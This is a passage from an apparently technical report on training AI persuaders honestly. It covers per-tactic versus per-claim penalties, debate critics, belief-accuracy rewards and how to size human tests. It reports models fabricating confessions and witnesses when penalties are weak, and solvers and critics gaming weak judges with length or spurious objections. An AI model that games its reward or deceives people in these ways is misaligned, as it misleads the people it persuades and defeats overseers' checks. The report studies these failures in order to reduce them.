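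With a penalty of 0.3, a tactic increases the total reward only if it raises the juror's final belief by more than 0.3. If an honest argument would bring the juror to 0.7, no tactic can do this, because belief cannot rise above 1. But if the real evidence would bring the juror only to 0.2, an invented confession that raises belief to 0.9 adds 0.7 to the reward and incurs a penalty of 0.3. The penalty therefore works best in strong cases and leaves a substantial reward for fabrication in weak ones.

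The auditor marks each tactic once per game, so fabrications after the first add no penalty. The next table uses invented numbers for a stubborn juror who starts at 0.1.

| Argument | Final belief | Reward without a penalty | With 0.3 per tactic | With 0.3 per fabricated claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One fabricated claim | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Six fabricated claims | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.55 | −0.95 |

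With a penalty per tactic, the argument with six fabrications gets the highest reward. With a penalty per claim, it gets the lowest, but the argument with one fabrication still scores slightly higher than the honest one. The penalty would have to be above 0.35 for the honest argument to score highest in this example.

GRPO makes the problem worse. If every game in a group contains at least one fabrication, every game gets the same 0.3 deduction for false information, and the deduction cancels out. Training then doesn't reward the persuader for reducing its fabrications from six to five.

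This may be why Wei and colleagues found distortion harder to reduce than coercion. Telling the juror to convict probably adds little to belief, so the persuader gains by dropping it. The list also divides coercion into seven tactics, each with its own penalty. An invented confession can add more than 0.3 to belief, and the persuader can then invent a witness and a letter without further penalty. This explanation is an inference. Alternatively, the models may not have recognised some fabrications, or the auditor may have been better at spotting coercive wording. Repeating the training with a penalty for each fabricated claim would help distinguish these explanations, and the auditor already lists the claims individually.

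### Adding an opponent

If the judge stays the same throughout training, the persuader has thousands of chances to find its weaknesses. Developers can also train an opponent to point out the persuader's faults to the judge.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on mathematics problems with known answers, so they could check the judge's verdicts. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both wrote solutions and criticised them. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the criticism and voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

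Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%. The stability is more useful than the extra two points, because a developer who lacks the answers cannot see when accuracy has peaked.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting criticisms to 50 to 150 words, though they acknowledge that this is sometimes too short for a clear explanation. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

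An opponent could help catch paltering, which is hard to anticipate in a rubric. If a persuader names only the five streets where collisions fell, an opponent with the city's data could earn reward by mentioning the other 15. But the opponent could also earn reward by inventing a street, so the fact-checker would have to check both sides. The result from mathematics may not fully apply here, since a judge can recheck algebra from the text alone but needs a source to check a collision figure.

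Whether hearing both sides helps also seems to depend on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to questions about unfamiliar science and technology. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. Human judges chose the right answer 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards (p = .028). In another condition, a single model argued for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge could question it, much as a receiver talks to a persuader. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

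The results for model judges were mixed. Without instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The evidence for human judges is encouraging but limited. Judging from the percentages, 92 people seem to have judged debates and 80 to have questioned a single model. With groups this small, 57.6% is not clearly above the 50% expected from guessing, and the gap between 57.6% and 48.8% could also be chance. The debate group started below 50%, so part of its improvement may have been chance too.

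Carro and colleagues also combined the judgments of several people. When they weighted each person's vote by confidence, groups were right 65.3% of the time after the debate, up from 45.8% before it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further, so a developer with a small human panel should probably collect separate votes.

These findings are compatible with a weak model judge having succeeded in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues measured whether a judge stayed reliable while another model trained against it. Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters, and measured whether a single debate improved the judge's answer. Adding an opponent might slow a model from learning to game the judge without making the judge's initial verdicts much better.

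### Rewarding more accurate beliefs

If the developer knows the truth, the reward can depend on whether the receiver's belief moved towards it:

accuracy reward = |truth − initial belief| − |truth − final belief|

Here truth is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Suppose a buyer's belief that a house has a garage rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The accuracy reward is +0.4 if there is a garage and −0.4 if there isn't. An ordinary belief-change reward would give a seller who claims there is a garage +0.4 in both cases.

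In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use this measure with the sign reversed, so that a higher score means falser beliefs. They call it belief misalignment, add it up over all the relevant facts and divide by the number of messages. Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deception, and their ratings correlated more strongly with belief misalignment (r = 0.79) than with the proportion of false messages (r = 0.61). This is plausible, since a true but misleading hint can also deceive someone.

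Adding up belief changes across facts lets an accurate statement about the garden cancel out a lie about the garage if both move the buyer's beliefs equally far. A stricter reward would penalise every movement away from the truth and give no credit for movements towards it on other facts.

Policy questions have no correct answer to check beliefs against, but they often depend on factual questions that do. In the invented city where collisions fell on 10 of 20 streets, the developer could ask the receiver, before and after the message, how many streets had fewer collisions. A message that names only five successes might move the receiver's estimate from 10 to 15, and it would lose reward for this even though every claim in it was true. The reward would still not penalize a made-up study that happened to lead the receiver to the right number, so the developer also needs to fact-check the message.

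### The nearest direct comparison

No published study appears to have trained one copy of a model on belief change and another on argument quality, then measured belief change and accuracy for each copy. The closest is by Abdulhai and colleagues, who trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to play a seller who tries to get a buyer, played by another language model, to view a house. They trained different versions for success at the task, for fewer false beliefs, or for both.

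| Training | Task reward (higher is better) | Belief misalignment (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| None, standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Task reward, with KTO | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Fewer false beliefs, with KTO | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Both, with KTO | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Fewer false beliefs, with REINFORCE | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Fewer false beliefs, with PPO | 0.40 | 0.11 |
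| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |

KTO trains a model on examples labelled good or bad, while REINFORCE and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) are reinforcement learning methods. The three KTO versions are the fairest comparison because they differ only in what was rewarded. Rewarding accurate beliefs reduced misalignment from 0.44 to 0.28 and left the task reward almost unchanged.

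But the version trained for task reward ended up worse at the task than the untrained model. The experiment therefore cannot show how successful training for persuasion would have changed the buyer's beliefs, or how much persuasiveness the model would have lost by being honest. Abdulhai and colleagues say PPO reduced deception by 77.6% relative to the instruction-tuned model without a significant sacrifice in performance, but task reward was 0.53 for the instruction-tuned model and 0.40 after PPO. Imitating filtered conversations reduced deception less but kept task reward at 0.52.

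The experiment compares a reward for success with a reward for leaving the buyer with accurate beliefs. None of these versions received a reward for argument quality, and a seller could earn the second reward with poor arguments.

### Testing a trained persuader

A developer could run the missing comparison as part of testing, using four versions of one model: untrained, trained on belief change, trained on quality, and trained on the combined reward. The three trained versions should have the same number of updates and the same topics. Each should also have several training runs, because a difference between single runs may be due to chance.

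The judges in the test should come from a different model family than the training judge and the simulated receiver. Even then, one automatic score is not enough. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) scored the answers from several methods for improving accuracy with each method's own reward, and the results conflicted with one another and with standard tests. It also found that one reward ranked the original model's answers above those of the model trained with that reward. Before relying on a judge, the developer can insert invented sources into some messages and count how many the judge finds.

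Measurements of belief change have to come from people, because Chen and colleagues found that models predict it poorly. The human test needs a control group and a follow-up about a month later.

The follow-up raises an ethical problem because some participants will have read false claims. In one experiment by Costello and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.6 points. A second conversation then corrected the false claims and lowered belief by 19.2 points, below its starting level. Correcting false claims immediately protects participants but makes it impossible to measure how long the original effect lasts. The delayed test should therefore use topics on which a month of false belief would do little harm, and end by correcting the false claims.

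Participants' ratings of the arguments are a poor substitute for fact-checking. In the same experiment, people rated arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5), although more of the claims for the theories were false (26.5% versus 11.8%).

The developer should report false claims per conversation as well as the accuracy rate. If training raises the number of claims per conversation from 5 to 20 and the accuracy rate from 80% to 85%, people read three false claims per conversation instead of one, even though the rate has improved. A persuader can also raise its accuracy rate by adding true but irrelevant claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* describes a reward based on supported claims that gave these the same credit as relevant ones. Reporting how many accurate claims are relevant to the question would expose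 this.

An audit of tactics should count every instance of a tactic, for the reason given in the penalty calculation, and check whether the persuader left out important evidence. Human auditors should review a sample of conversations from the end of training before seeing the model auditor's answers.

Some test topics should be unlike anything in training. Wei and colleagues found that the penalty's benefits carried over to conversations about houses and nutrition, as did the fabrication learned in training without a penalty. The test should also include positions with little evidence behind them, and results for these should be reported separately, because an average over mostly easy topics would hide fabrication on the hard ones.

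### How many claims to check

Selection by the reward model in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues lowered the accuracy rate by 2.22 percentage points, and 81% of all claims in those experiments were accurate. To detect a drop of that size, a developer needs roughly this many claims for each version of the persuader:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.81 × 0.19 ÷ 0.0222² ≈ 4,900

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size. The formula assumes that claims have the same variance in both versions. Using each version's own variance gives about 5,100.

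Both figures also assume that claims are independent, but claims in the same conversation tend to be accurate or inaccurate together. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of claims per conversation and ρ is the correlation between them. Costello and colleagues counted about 12 relevant, checkable claims per conversation. If ρ is 0.1, which is only a guess, the multiplier is 2.1, and the developer needs about 10,300 claims, or 860 conversations, for each version. At nine minutes per conversation, each version takes about 130 hours of participants' time, not counting any follow-up. A pilot study could estimate ρ better.

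Mistakes by the fact-checker further increase the number of claims needed. If it misses 20% of false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones, a real drop of 2.22 points will look like a drop of 1.67, and the developer will need almost 80% more claims to detect it.
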